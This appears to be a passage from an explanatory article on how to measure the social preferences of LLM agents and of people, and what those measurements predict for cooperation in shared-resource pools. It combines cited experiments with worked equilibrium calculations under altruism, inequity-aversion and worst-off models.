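where λ (lambda) is the weight on total welfare. A self-interested agent has a λ of zero. In the five-agent pool, anything above one third is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The agent then chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β × V(*a*)). The number β (beta) measures precision: at zero the agent picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the action it values most.

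In one of the games, two retail chains each decide whether to engage their staff in an AI programme or impose it on them. If both engage, each scores 5, and if both impose, each scores 0. If only one imposes, it scores 9 and the other scores −5. If an agent expects the other chain to engage, engaging gives it 5 and a combined score of 10, while imposing gives it 9 and a combined score of 4. It therefore prefers to engage when 5 + 10λ is greater than 9 + 4λ, which means λ is above two thirds.

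A selfish agent, with a λ of zero, will still sometimes engage by mistake. With payoffs rescaled so that the largest is 1, as in the study, such an agent would engage about 26% of the time if its β were 2.3 and about 1% of the time if its β were 9.6. A tester who ignored β would mistake the lower-β agent's errors for generosity.

An agent's best choice also depends on what it expects from the other player. The fit assumes that both players choose by the same noisy rule and that each takes the other's noise into account. Huang, Tharas and colleagues then searched for the pair of λ and β that made each model's observed choices most likely. Their estimates, published in May 2026, come from 30 two-player scenarios per model, with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to pursue:

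| Model | Weight on total welfare (λ) | 95% interval for λ | Precision (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10 (the search limit) | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 | 4.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 to 0 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 7.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 9.63 |

Four of the five models played much as self-interested agents would. GPT-4o, the oldest, clearly did not, but its exact weight is uncertain. When β is small, the predicted choices depend mainly on the product βλ, so a very generous, erratic player looks the same as a less generous, steadier one. Huang, Tharas and colleagues therefore treat GPT-4o's weight of 4.10 as a lower estimate. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices fit a negative weight best, meaning that it was more competitive than a merely selfish player, but its estimated weight is zero because the method did not allow negative weights.

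The researchers listed every payoff in the prompts to steer the models towards rational play, which may have lowered the estimates. When instructed to pursue the group's payoff, the same models cooperated almost every time in a harder version of these games. The weights in the table therefore describe a model under a particular prompt, and a designer who changes the prompt has to measure them again.

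### Generous in allocation tests, selfish in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts compared the two kinds of measurement directly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen allocation tests, most of them standard in economics and psychology. The models also played three dilemmas against a scripted partner: a public good, a common-pool resource, and a game in which both players risk a loss if together they contribute too little.

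For each setting, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model put on money, how it divided that weight between its own payoff and its partner's, and how much weight it put on the gap between the two payoffs and on an environmental effect. In the games, they also estimated several ways a model might fail to act on its preferences, such as discounting later rounds, planning only one round ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating its last action out of habit, or occasionally picking at random. Leaving these out could make a short-sighted model look selfish.

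With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own in the allocation tests. In all three games, they gave it almost no weight. This difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. The models showed almost no concern about the gap between the two payoffs in either setting. A designer who relied on the allocation tests would have overestimated how much the agents would value a partner's payoff in the games.

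The estimates from games were more useful. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and error rates fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model perfectly followed the preferences in its instructions. Estimates from the game about avoiding a joint loss best predicted choices in the other two games.

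The study also shows how far instructions can replace measurement. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions of what an agent should value, and the models followed their broad direction well. Agents told to care only about their own payoff, or only about their partner's, mostly did so. Finer differences largely disappeared. In the games, agents meant to put a third of their weight on money averaged 0.47, and those meant to put half on it averaged 0.48. Agents told to care only about the environment put 98% of their weight on it in the joint-loss game but 42% in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues tried only one wording of each description and each game, so other wordings might give different figures.

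### Step-by-step reasoning and giving

A model's apparent objective can also change with how long it thinks. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (February 2025), Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o a single choice in a group of four. It could keep its endowment or contribute it to a pool that would be doubled and shared equally. Answering in one step, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it reasoned through 15 steps first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by a similar amount.

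GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not always neutral. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. But models trained to reason showed the same pattern. OpenAI's o1 contributed in 20 of 100 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its Thinking version in 2. DeepSeek's V3 contributed in 23, and its reasoning model R1 in none. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, using games with punishments and rewards.

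Reasoning didn't necessarily make these models selfish in every respect. When o1 had to divide an endowment between itself and a passive partner, it gave away 42% on average, compared with GPT-4o's 50%. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would have given nothing. As with the models Abels and colleagues tested, most of the selfishness appeared when the payoff depended on what others did.

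The effect also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor using versions trained to reason affected cooperation overall. Downes and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which in Li and Shirado's game is keeping the endowment. One of Kumar and colleagues' games rewards everyone for jointly choosing high effort, so an average over all six could hide shifts in opposite directions. Whether or not this explains the result, testers should use the reasoning setting the agents will have in the pool.

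### Predicting how a group will do

These measurements are useful only if they help predict what happens when agents work together. In April 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested their 41 models on data analysis. In each project, four small teams of agents, all running on the same model, worked in sequence to produce a scientific report and paid for their tokens from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. The researchers ran 17,388 projects and scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. They then checked whether a model's behaviour in the games predicted its scores after controlling for its size and general ability.

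Models' behavior in the games did predict how good their reports were, but more cooperative models did not always write better reports. The most consistent predictor was a game in which players draw on a common stock to improve their own work, and everyone fails if either of two groups falls short. Models that drew more in this game wrote reports that were less accurate, lower in quality and less complete. Models that took more from an ordinary common-pool resource also wrote less accurate reports, but their reports scored higher for quality. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

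Because the signs are mixed, adding up the game results into a single cooperation score could be misleading. Some of the games also measure similar behaviour, which makes it hard to separate their contributions. The agents in each project all had the same goal of finishing the report, so the study tests teamwork on a shared budget, not conflict between objectives. The games are faster to run than the projects. A round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one project, and about 20 rounds gave reliable estimates.

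Li and Shirado tested mixed groups of four, made up of GPT-4o and o1, over ten rounds. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5%, almost exactly the average of the two models' rates when they played alone. It then fell below 50%, as GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, while o1 contributed somewhat more. The single-decision measurements predicted the starting rate well but did not predict the decline, because they did not capture how each model responds to the others.

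Inferring individual objectives from a group's results is even riskier. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*). Participants played many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. In this two-player game, each side is tempted to exploit the other. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with overall cooperation that fell early and then levelled off, as people's had.

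The individual agents were much less like people. On a regular grid, where each player had about four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, but on the grid, Llama agents that had defected in the previous round were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones, but did not correct how the agents responded to their neighbours.

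A designer cannot assume that untested agents include the same shares of free-riders and conditional cooperators as human groups. Copies of one model running under the same prompt behave similarly, so a few dozen trials of one copy are enough to learn a good deal about the others. But a pool of such copies may lack the variety of human groups, where some people keep giving after others have stopped.

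## Predicting what a mixed group will do

To predict what a group will do, a designer combines the agents' measured weights with the payoffs of a particular pool. The designer proposes a pattern of contributions and checks, agent by agent, whether it is an equilibrium.

In the pool of GPU-hours, each of n agents has 10 hours and contributes g of them. If G stands for everyone's contributions together, an agent ends with

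x = 10 − g + m × G.

The example has five agents and an m of 0.5. Economists have proposed several formulas for how an agent might weigh its own payoff against the others', and these formulas lead to very different predictions.

### A weight on the total

The simplest formula describes an *altruist*, which values its own payoff plus a weight λ on everyone's total:

V = x + λ × (sum of all payoffs).

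Contributing one hour costs the agent 1 − m and adds nm − 1 to the total. The agent therefore contributes when

λ ≥ (1 − m)/(nm − 1),

which in the example is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The threshold depends heavily on the pool. At m = 0.3 the agent would need a λ of 1.4, and at m = 0.8 one fifteenth would do.

This condition doesn't depend on what the other agents contribute. An altruist above the threshold puts in all ten hours even alongside four free-riders, while one below it puts in nothing, whatever the others do. The designer can therefore predict the outcome just by counting the agents above the threshold. Of the five models for which Huang, Tharas and colleagues estimated λ, only GPT-4o was clearly above one third.

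### Inequity aversion and a single free-rider

The best-known alternative comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Their inequity-averse agent compares its payoff with that of each other agent:

U = x − a × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead)/(n − 1) − b × (sum of the amounts by which it is ahead of others)/(n − 1).

The weight on envy is a and the weight on guilt is b (α and β in the original). Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as b, and that b is at least 0 but below 1. They consider b = 1 implausible because an agent with that weight would throw away an hour to reduce its lead by an hour.

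Their proposition on public goods without punishment has three parts:

1. An agent with m + b below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. An hour in the pool brings back m hours and relieves at most b hours' worth of guilt, which together are less than the hour it gave up.
2. Let k be the number of such agents. If k/(n − 1) is greater than m/2, the only equilibrium is an empty pool.
3. If k/(n − 1) is less than (m + b − 1)/(a + b) for every remaining agent, there are also equilibria with contributions. In these, the k agents give nothing and all the others give the same amount.

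If all five agents in the example have a b of at least 0.5, they can sustain any equal contribution from 0 to 10 hours. If one of the five is self-interested, k/(n − 1) and m/2 both equal one quarter. The proposition does not settle this borderline case, but Fehr and Schmidt's proof does, and the case is easy to work out directly.

Suppose four agents each contribute the same amount and the fifth gives nothing. If one of the four cuts its contribution by an hour, it ends half an hour richer. It is also one hour less far behind the free-rider, which relieves a/4 of envy, and one hour ahead of the other three contributors, which adds 3b/4 of guilt. It will therefore keep up its contribution only if

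3b/4 ≥ 1/2 + a/4, or 3b ≥ 2 + a.

Since a is at least b, this would require b to be at least 1, which the model excludes. The result is the same if contributions are unequal, because the same calculation applies to the contributor who gives least. So one free-rider in a group of five rules out any equilibrium in which anyone contributes, however strongly the other four dislike inequality.

A higher marginal return, m, can restore contributions. For any m, the condition is 3b − a ≥ 4(1 − m), where a is the envy weight and b is the guilt weight. If the four contributors have a guilt weight of 0.6 and an envy weight of 1, they can sustain contributions beside one free-rider once m reaches 0.8. With an envy weight of 4, no m below 1 is enough. Adding contributors can also help. With m still at 0.5, eight agents with both weights at 0.7 can sustain contributions beside one free-rider.

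The result also depends on the assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Fehr and Schmidt base this assumption on evidence about people, and it may not hold for software. An agent with guilt but no envy would keep contributing beside one free-rider at m = 0.5 if its b were at least two thirds.

### Agents that look to the worst-off

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), combine concern for the total with concern for the lowest payoff:

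V = (1 − w) × x + w × [δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of all payoffs)].

The weight w measures how much the agent cares about the group, and δ (delta) determines how it divides that concern. With δ = 0, the agent is an altruist, and the threshold of one third for λ becomes one quarter for w. With δ = 1, it has a pure worst-off objective, which puts weight 1 − w on its own payoff and w on the lowest payoff.

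Suppose that two or more agents with this worst-off objective contribute equal amounts and everyone else free-rides. The contributors then have the lowest payoffs in the group. If one of them cuts its contribution by an hour, its own payoff rises by 1 − m, but the other contributors, who are now the worst off, lose m. It keeps contributing if

w × m ≥ (1 − w) × (1 − m), which simplifies to w ≥ 1 − m.

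Nor would it give more than the others, because that would lower both its own payoff and the lowest payoff.

The condition no longer depends on the number of free-riders. An inequity-averse agent dislikes having less than a free-rider, but an agent that puts weight w on the worst-off agent's payoff ignores how well the free-riders do. Besides its own payoff, it considers only those of the other contributors, whom it would hurt by leaving. Suppose there are two free-riders and three contributors that each give 10 hours. Each contributor ends with 15. If one of them kept its hours, it would end with 20 and the other two with 10 each. At w = 0.6, staying is worth 15 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, so it stays. At w = 0.4, leaving is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, so it leaves.

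As in the first example, a lone worst-off agent contributes nothing, so an empty pool is always an equilibrium among worst-off agents who start with equal hours. The three contributors could settle on any equal contribution from zero to 10 hours each.

The table shows the highest total, in GPU-hours, that the example group can reach in equilibrium if all the agents other than the free-riders share one objective:

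| Free-riders among the five | Altruists (λ above 1/3) | Inequity-averse agents (b above 0.5, a at least b) | Worst-off agents (w above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 110 | 50 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 65 | 50 | 50 |

Altruists always reach the total shown. Inequity-averse and worst-off agents may also end up at 50 in every row, because each waits for the others.

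One altruist can end the waiting among worst-off agents, because it contributes regardless of what the others do, and every agent with a w above 0.5 then matches it. The altruist makes no difference to inequity-averse agents that share the pool with a free-rider, because they still cannot meet the condition 3b ≥ 2 + a.

Agents with a mixed objective can also contribute without an altruist in the group. An agent that weighs the total and the lowest payoff equally (δ = 0.5) joins other contributors if w is at least one third, and contributes even alone if w is at least one half. Agents with w of at least one half therefore cannot get stuck with an empty pool.

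### Poor free-riders and contributors who lose

The calculations so far assume that everyone starts with 10 hours, so the free-riders end up richest. Suppose instead that the free-rider starts with 2 hours and the other four agents, each with a w of 0.6, start with 10. If nobody contributes, the free-rider has the lowest payoff. Each hour that another agent contributes raises that payoff by half an hour, so any of the four would contribute even if the others did not. A lone contributor stops at 8 hours, when its payoff equals the free-rider's.

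An empty pool is then no longer an equilibrium. The four agents each contribute between 8 and 10 hours, and at 8 hours all five end with 18. Inequity-averse agents with a b of at least 0.5 can also sustain up to 8 hours each here, because up to that point none of them has less than the free-rider. In the original example, they withhold their hours because they would end with less than the free-rider, not because it free-rides.

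Inequality can also make cooperation harder. Fehr and Schmidt expect cooperation to fail when a public good is worth much more to some members than to others, because efficiency and equality then conflict. This is a realistic worry for a data pool, where the value of the pool, m, differs between hospitals.

Contributors can also end up worse off than if the pool did not exist. If c agents give everything, each ends with 10 × m × c hours, which is less than the original 10 whenever m × c is below 1. At m = 0.5 this happens only to a lone contributor, but at m = 0.4 it also happens to two. Suppose m = 0.4 and two worst-off agents with a w of 0.7 contribute everything beside three free-riders. The contributors end with 8 hours each and the free-riders with 18. If one contributor stopped, it would have 14 hours and the other would have 4. It values that outcome at 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7, less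 than the 8 it gets now, so it keeps contributing. If both stopped, they would have 10 hours each and the lowest payoff would rise from 8 to 10, but neither can achieve this alone.

A designer should therefore compare the contributors' payoffs with the 10 hours they began with, as well as with what each would get by leaving on its own.

### Which formula fits people better

Economists have tested these formulas on people for more than twenty years. Charness and Rabin recorded 1,697 decisions by 467 participants in 29 simple games. In one choice, a participant could leave both players with 400 units, or take 375 and give the other player 750. About half took the 375, which put them far behind the other player. An inequity-averse person would not do that. Few participants paid to reduce a gap by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority lowered it when doing so was free.

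Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) similarly found that concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and selfishness together explained most participants' choices. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but apparently only because it often predicts the same choice as concern for the worst-off would.

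Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were students of economics and business, who had chosen their subject and had learnt in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They found that people from other fields cared much less about the total payoff. They first attributed Engelmann and Strobel's result to this difference in participants, but in a later version wrote only that the difference "partly" explains it. The objection mainly weakens the case for giving weight to the total. It affects the case for the worst-off objective less, because lessons about efficiency would not have encouraged students to favour the worst-off.

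The choice of formula greatly changes the predicted size of a pool. With one free-rider in five, inequity aversion predicts 50 GPU-hours, while a worst-off objective allows up to 110. Ordinary public goods experiments cannot easily distinguish the two models, because both also allow an empty pool.

These experiments do show that altruists above the threshold were a minority. Fehr and Schmidt collected final-round results from twelve experimental groups with 1,042 participants in total, of whom 73% contributed nothing. Such an altruist contributes regardless of what the others do, so at most 27% of participants can have been one. Three of the groups used the example's numbers, five people and an m of 0.5, and in these between 54% and 66% gave nothing. Contributions also depended on m, as all the formulas predict. In one study, 83% gave nothing when m was 0.3 and 57% when it was 0.75.

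Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in their review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. This is consistent with the high rate of free-riding if many of those who gave nothing were conditional cooperators.

### Larger groups

The formulas differ more in their predictions about group size. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, recruited American workers online to play two games once each. The first was a public goods game with an m of 0.5, played in groups of 4 or 40. In the second, played in groups of 2 or 11, each player could pay 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents for the other players to share.

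The two games differ in how group size affects the benefit of a contribution. In the first, a contribution is worth the same to each member however large the group is, so its total benefit grows with the group. In the second, the total benefit is fixed, so each member's share shrinks as the group grows. A jointly trained model resembles the first game, and giving up a fixed amount of compute for others to divide resembles the second.

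Each formula implies a minimum weight at which a player cooperates when everyone else does:

| Formula | First game, from 4 to 40 players | Second game, from 2 to 11 players |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the total (λ) | falls from 0.50 to 0.03 | stays at 0.50 |
| Guilt (b) | stays at 0.50 | rises from 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Weight on the lowest payoff (w) | stays at 0.50 | rises from 0.25 to 0.77 |
| What people did | larger groups gave more | larger groups cooperated less |

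No single-motive formula in the table predicts the results of both games. Altruism explains the first result, and guilt or concern for the worst-off explains the second. Barcelo and Capraro note that Charness and Rabin's full formula, which combines altruism with concern for the worst-off, predicts both. The stakes were small, each condition had between 62 and 78 participants, and the second result is much less certain statistically than the first. But the full formula also fits the experiments on ready-made splits, so a designer who has to pick one formula to predict people's behavior should probably start with it.

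People may also cooperate without caring about anyone else's payoff. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) assume that people act as if others might notice a plan to defect and respond by defecting too. Cooperating in a two-player dilemma then makes sense if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of being noticed and by the chance that the other player would otherwise cooperate, exceeds the cost. With a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, the product of the two chances must exceed one third. Such beliefs are unwarranted in an anonymous experiment but would be correct for agents that write their plans in a shared log.

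### How firm are the envy and guilt weights?

To predict how many human groups will cooperate, one needs to know how the weights vary across the population. Fehr and Schmidt took theirs from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. People often reject low offers, which suggests envy, and about 40% of proposers offer an equal split, which Fehr and Schmidt read as guilt:

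| Envy weight (a) | Share of people | Guilt weight (b) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | | |

At m = 0.5, only people with a b of 0.6 would contribute, and a group of four can sustain contributions only if all four members have that b. The probability of that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and for a group of five it is about 1%. Fehr and Schmidt compared these probabilities with the 73% who gave nothing in the final round and judged the model consistent with most individual choices.

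In 2010, the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that the ultimatum results do not determine the weights precisely enough for agreement with other games to count as a successful prediction. Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism was unsubstantiated. In their 1999 paper, they had already called the comparison crude and proposed a stricter test, in which the same people play several games and the weights estimated from one game have to predict their choices in another.

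The critics seem to be right on this point. A selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject anything less will also offer half, so we can't tell from the share of equal splits how many people feel guilt. The public goods data can't correct the estimate either, because even if 60% of people had a high guilt weight instead of 40%, only 13% of groups of four could cooperate, and a model in which everyone is selfish predicts almost the same result. The model also predicts that almost nobody will contribute in the final round, but at least a third of participants did in the three experiments that match the example. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that random error may account for much of this.

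None of this affects the proposition, which is algebraic, but it does mean that a designer should not borrow the population shares, least of all for AI agents. Abels and colleagues essentially applied the stricter test that Fehr and Schmidt proposed to language models, by fitting weights in one game and using them to predict another.

### Reciprocity

All the formulas so far depend only on payoffs, but people also care how those payoffs came about. In an ultimatum game, people accept lower offers from a random device than from another person. Their responses also depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, describe an experiment in which the proposer offered to keep 8 units and give the responder 2. Responders were more likely to accept if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep all 10 than if it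 had been an equal split.

Matthew Rabin proposed the first well-known model of this behaviour in 1993. In his model, players reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones, and they judge an intention by whether the action gives them more or less than a fair share. A player's payoff then depends partly on its beliefs about what the others intended, which makes the model much harder to solve. The model also covers only two players who move at the same time. When Fehr and Schmidt applied it to a dilemma with successive moves, it predicted that the second player might cooperate even after the first had defected, which people almost never do. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger developed a version for successive moves that avoids this problem.

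Charness and Rabin measured how strong the effect is. Their participants made a sacrifice to help another player in 44% of cases when that player had made no earlier choice, in 36% when the player had just helped them, and in 11% when the player had hurt them. The last figure comes from only 66 decisions in two games, but the drop is large. People became much less likely to help after selfish treatment, which Charness and Rabin call *concern withdrawal*, but did not become more generous after kindness. In their fuller model, each player can earn demerits, which reduce the weight that others put on that player's payoff and can make the weight negative.

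Concern withdrawal turns an altruist into a conditional cooperator. Suppose an altruist ignores the payoffs of free-riders entirely. If there are f of them, contributing an hour now adds only (n − f)m − 1 to the total it cares about, so its threshold becomes

λ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − f)m − 1).

In the five-agent pool, the required weight λ is 1/3 with no free-riders, 1/2 with one, and 1 with two. With three, no weight is enough. So an agent with a λ of 0.4 would contribute in a group without free-riders but stop as soon as it found one.

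Withdrawing concern from free-riders changes much less for worst-off agents. Free-riders who started with equal hours are never the poorest, so ignoring them leaves the condition w ≥ 1 − m unchanged. Worst-off agents would leave the pool only if they actively wanted to harm the free-riders.

### Wording and unused options

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews seven regularities in human experiments. Formulas based on payoffs explain three well: people give money away, reject unfair offers and cooperate in one-off dilemmas. The formulas poorly explain the other four, which concern honesty, the options available and the words in the instructions.

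People cooperated at different rates in the same dilemma depending on whether it was called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". In another experiment, participants chose between an equal division and an unequal one with a higher total. More people picked the equal division when the experimenters labelled it "more fair", and more picked the unequal one when they labelled it "more generous".

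Adding an option that most people don't use can have a similar effect. In an experiment by the economist John List, participants had $10 and could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List also let participants take $1 from the other person, only 20% did so, but giving nothing became the most common choice. A formula based only on payoffs can't explain why some people stopped giving, because every earlier division was still available.

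Capraro and Perc argue that such results make more sense if people follow their own standards of what is right in a situation. For pools, this means that a weight measured in a game about giving may not apply in a game about taking, even if the payoffs are identical. Language models are probably no less prone to this problem, since their fitted weights already shift with the prompt. The thresholds still show how large a weight the pool requires, but the designer has to measure the agents' weights using the names and options the agents will see in use.

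### What agents believe about one another

An altruist's decision in the GPU pool does not depend on what it expects the others to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that this is a special case. It studies two players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma who each put some weight on the other's payoff but do not know the other's weight.

If both cooperate, each gets R, and if neither does, each gets P. If only one cooperates, that player gets S and the other gets T. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to its partner cooperating. The player then cooperates if its weight on the partner's payoff is at least

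[(1 − q)(P − S) + q(T − R)] / [(1 − q)(T − P) + q(R − S)].

The numerator is what the player expects to lose by cooperating, and the denominator is what it expects the partner to gain. Fear, P − S, is the player's loss from cooperating when the partner defects, and temptation, T − R, is its gain from defecting when the partner cooperates. As the player becomes more confident that the partner will cooperate, the weight it needs in order to cooperate rises if temptation is greater than fear and falls if fear is greater.

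When fear dominates, the same payoffs and distribution of weights can produce two equilibria, because players' expectations can be self-fulfilling. In Hashidate's example, R is 1, P is 0, S is −2 and T is 2, and players' weights are spread evenly between one third and 1. If players expect their partners to defect, only those with a weight of 1 cooperate, which is practically nobody. Everyone cooperates if they expect cooperation, because the weight required is then only one third.

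In the GPU pool, fear and temptation are equal because an agent loses half an hour for each hour it contributes, whatever the others do. Its beliefs about the others therefore don't affect its choice. They would if the pool needed a minimum size. Suppose a shared model is useless until the agents have put in 30 hours, and beyond that the pool returns hours as before. An altruist that expects nobody else to contribute would expect to waste its 10 hours by contributing. An agent that expects exactly two others to contribute everything would expect 15 hours back for its own 10, so it would join even if it were self-interested. Data pools may often have such a minimum, since a model trained on too few records can be worthless.

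Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own beliefs and, to be safe, act on more pessimistic ones. In one example, a player's best guess is that there is a 64% chance a partner is sufficiently altruistic. Moderate doubt lowers the probability the player acts on to 57%, stronger doubt to 36% and extreme doubt to about 1%. Cooperation is no longer viable below 50% on Hashidate's criterion, so the stronger doubt rules it out even though neither the partners nor the original guess has changed.

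The study's result for players who know each other's weights wrongly implies that two entirely selfish players would cooperate when fear dominates. Both would defect, because defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does. The formula for players who don't know each other's weights avoids this error because it compares a player's own weight with its own threshold.

The study covers only two players and does not test its predictions on people or AI agents. Its multiple equilibria nevertheless resemble those of worst-off and inequity-averse agents in the GPU pool, where the weights permit both a full pool and an empty one. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that an equilibrium model cannot explain how play develops over time. Two groups with the same mix of agents may therefore reach different equilibria because one had a more generous first round.

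## Whether conditional cooperation lasts when some agents free-ride

In an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its contribution on its own, but agents may not reach an equilibrium, or return to it after one of them deviates. Whether they do depends on how each agent adjusts its contribution after seeing what the others did. Conditional cooperators base their contributions on those of others, so a few free-riders can reduce contributions across the whole group. The size of the drop depends on exactly what the cooperators respond to in the others' behavior.

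### Matching the average of the others

Suppose the five agents with 10 GPU-hours each play many rounds. A *matcher* contributes whatever the other four contributed on average in the previous round. If all five are matchers and start by contributing the same amount, whether 10 hours or 6, they keep contributing that amount.

Agents that match the average contribution of the others do not recover from mistakes. Suppose five such agents each contribute 10 hours per round, until one loses its connection and contributes nothing for a single round. In the next round, that agent contributes 10 hours and the other four contribute 7.5 each, which makes 40 hours instead of 50. Further matching changes the individual contributions but not the total, so the agents settle at 8 hours each. A second lost connection lowers this to 6.4 hours.

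A permanent free-rider has the effect of a slip in every round. Each of the four matchers sees three contributors and one zero, so contributions shrink by a quarter each round. With two free-riders they halve. The table shows what each matcher contributes:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 matchers, 1 free-rider | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
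| 3 matchers, 2 free-riders | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 matchers, 1 free-rider, 1 agent that always gives 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

If k of n agents free-ride and each of the others matches the average that the other agents contributed in the previous round, contributions shrink by the fraction k/(n − 1) each round. Fehr and Schmidt use the same ratio in their condition for when no one contributes.

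The decay also hurts the free-rider. If it had contributed 10 hours every round, the matchers would have done the same, leaving it with 25 each round. By contributing nothing, it gets 30 in the first round, 25 in the second and about 21 in the third. Its running total is slightly higher than if it had contributed through the third round, and lower from the fourth round on. Permanent free-riding beside matchers therefore benefits an agent only if the pool is short-lived or the agent gives the future little weight.

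In the bottom row of the table, one agent always contributes 10 hours. The matchers then settle at 5 hours each, which is also the average contribution of the other four agents. They reach that level from any starting point, even from zero. The pool holds 25 hours, and the unconditional contributor ends each round with 12.5 hours, the matchers with 17.5 each and the free-rider with 22.5. If there are u unconditional contributors and k free-riders, matchers settle at 10 × u/(u + k) hours, which is one reason to consider deliberately adding unconditional contributors.

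### Whom the agents match

If the four matchers ignored the free-rider and matched only the average of their fellow contributors, each would see three others giving 10 and keep giving 10. The free-rider would still end with 30 hours and the contributors with 20, but contributions would not decay. To match this way, the agents have to see who contributed what. If the pool publishes only the total, a matcher cannot tell whether three of the other agents gave 10 and one gave nothing, or all four gave 7.5.

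The preference models lead to different kinds of matching. When everyone starts with the same hours, the agent that contributes most has the lowest payoff. An agent whose worst-off objective puts a weight w above 0.5 on the lowest payoff therefore raises its contribution until it matches the most generous of the other agents, and a free-rider doesn't change how much it contributes.

An inequity-averse agent whose guilt weight b is between 0.5 and 1, and whose envy weight is at least as high, does the opposite and matches the least generous of the others. As long as all the others give more than it does, giving an extra hour leaves it half an hour worse off but relieves more than half an hour's worth of guilt. Giving more than even one of them isn't worthwhile because of the added envy. If four such agents were grouped with a free-rider and expected the others to repeat their last contributions,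 they would drop from 10 hours to zero in a single round.

Two groups can have the same full-contribution equilibrium when all five agents cooperate, but with one free-rider, contributions can stay at 10 in one group and fall to zero in the other.

### Decay among people

Human contributions usually fall gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) investigated why in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods*, with 140 students in Zurich. Participants played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens, with a marginal return of 0.4. They all filled in a contribution table, as in the 2001 experiment, and also played ten ordinary rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round to limit the benefit of building a reputation. In each round, participants also guessed what the others would contribute and earned a little extra if they were right.

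According to the tables, 55% of participants were conditional cooperators, 23% were free-riders, 12% had hump-shaped entries, and 10% fitted no category. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.64 tokens a round, with declines in all six sessions.

Contributions might have fallen because people became more pessimistic about the others, or because they wanted to give a little less than the others gave. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the two explanations. Participants had adjusted their expectations slowly, giving a weight of 0.57 to their last guess and 0.42 to what the others had just contributed. Contributions stayed level when simulated players formed expectations this way and matched them perfectly, but fell when the players followed the real participants' tables instead. This simulated decline closely matched the actual one.

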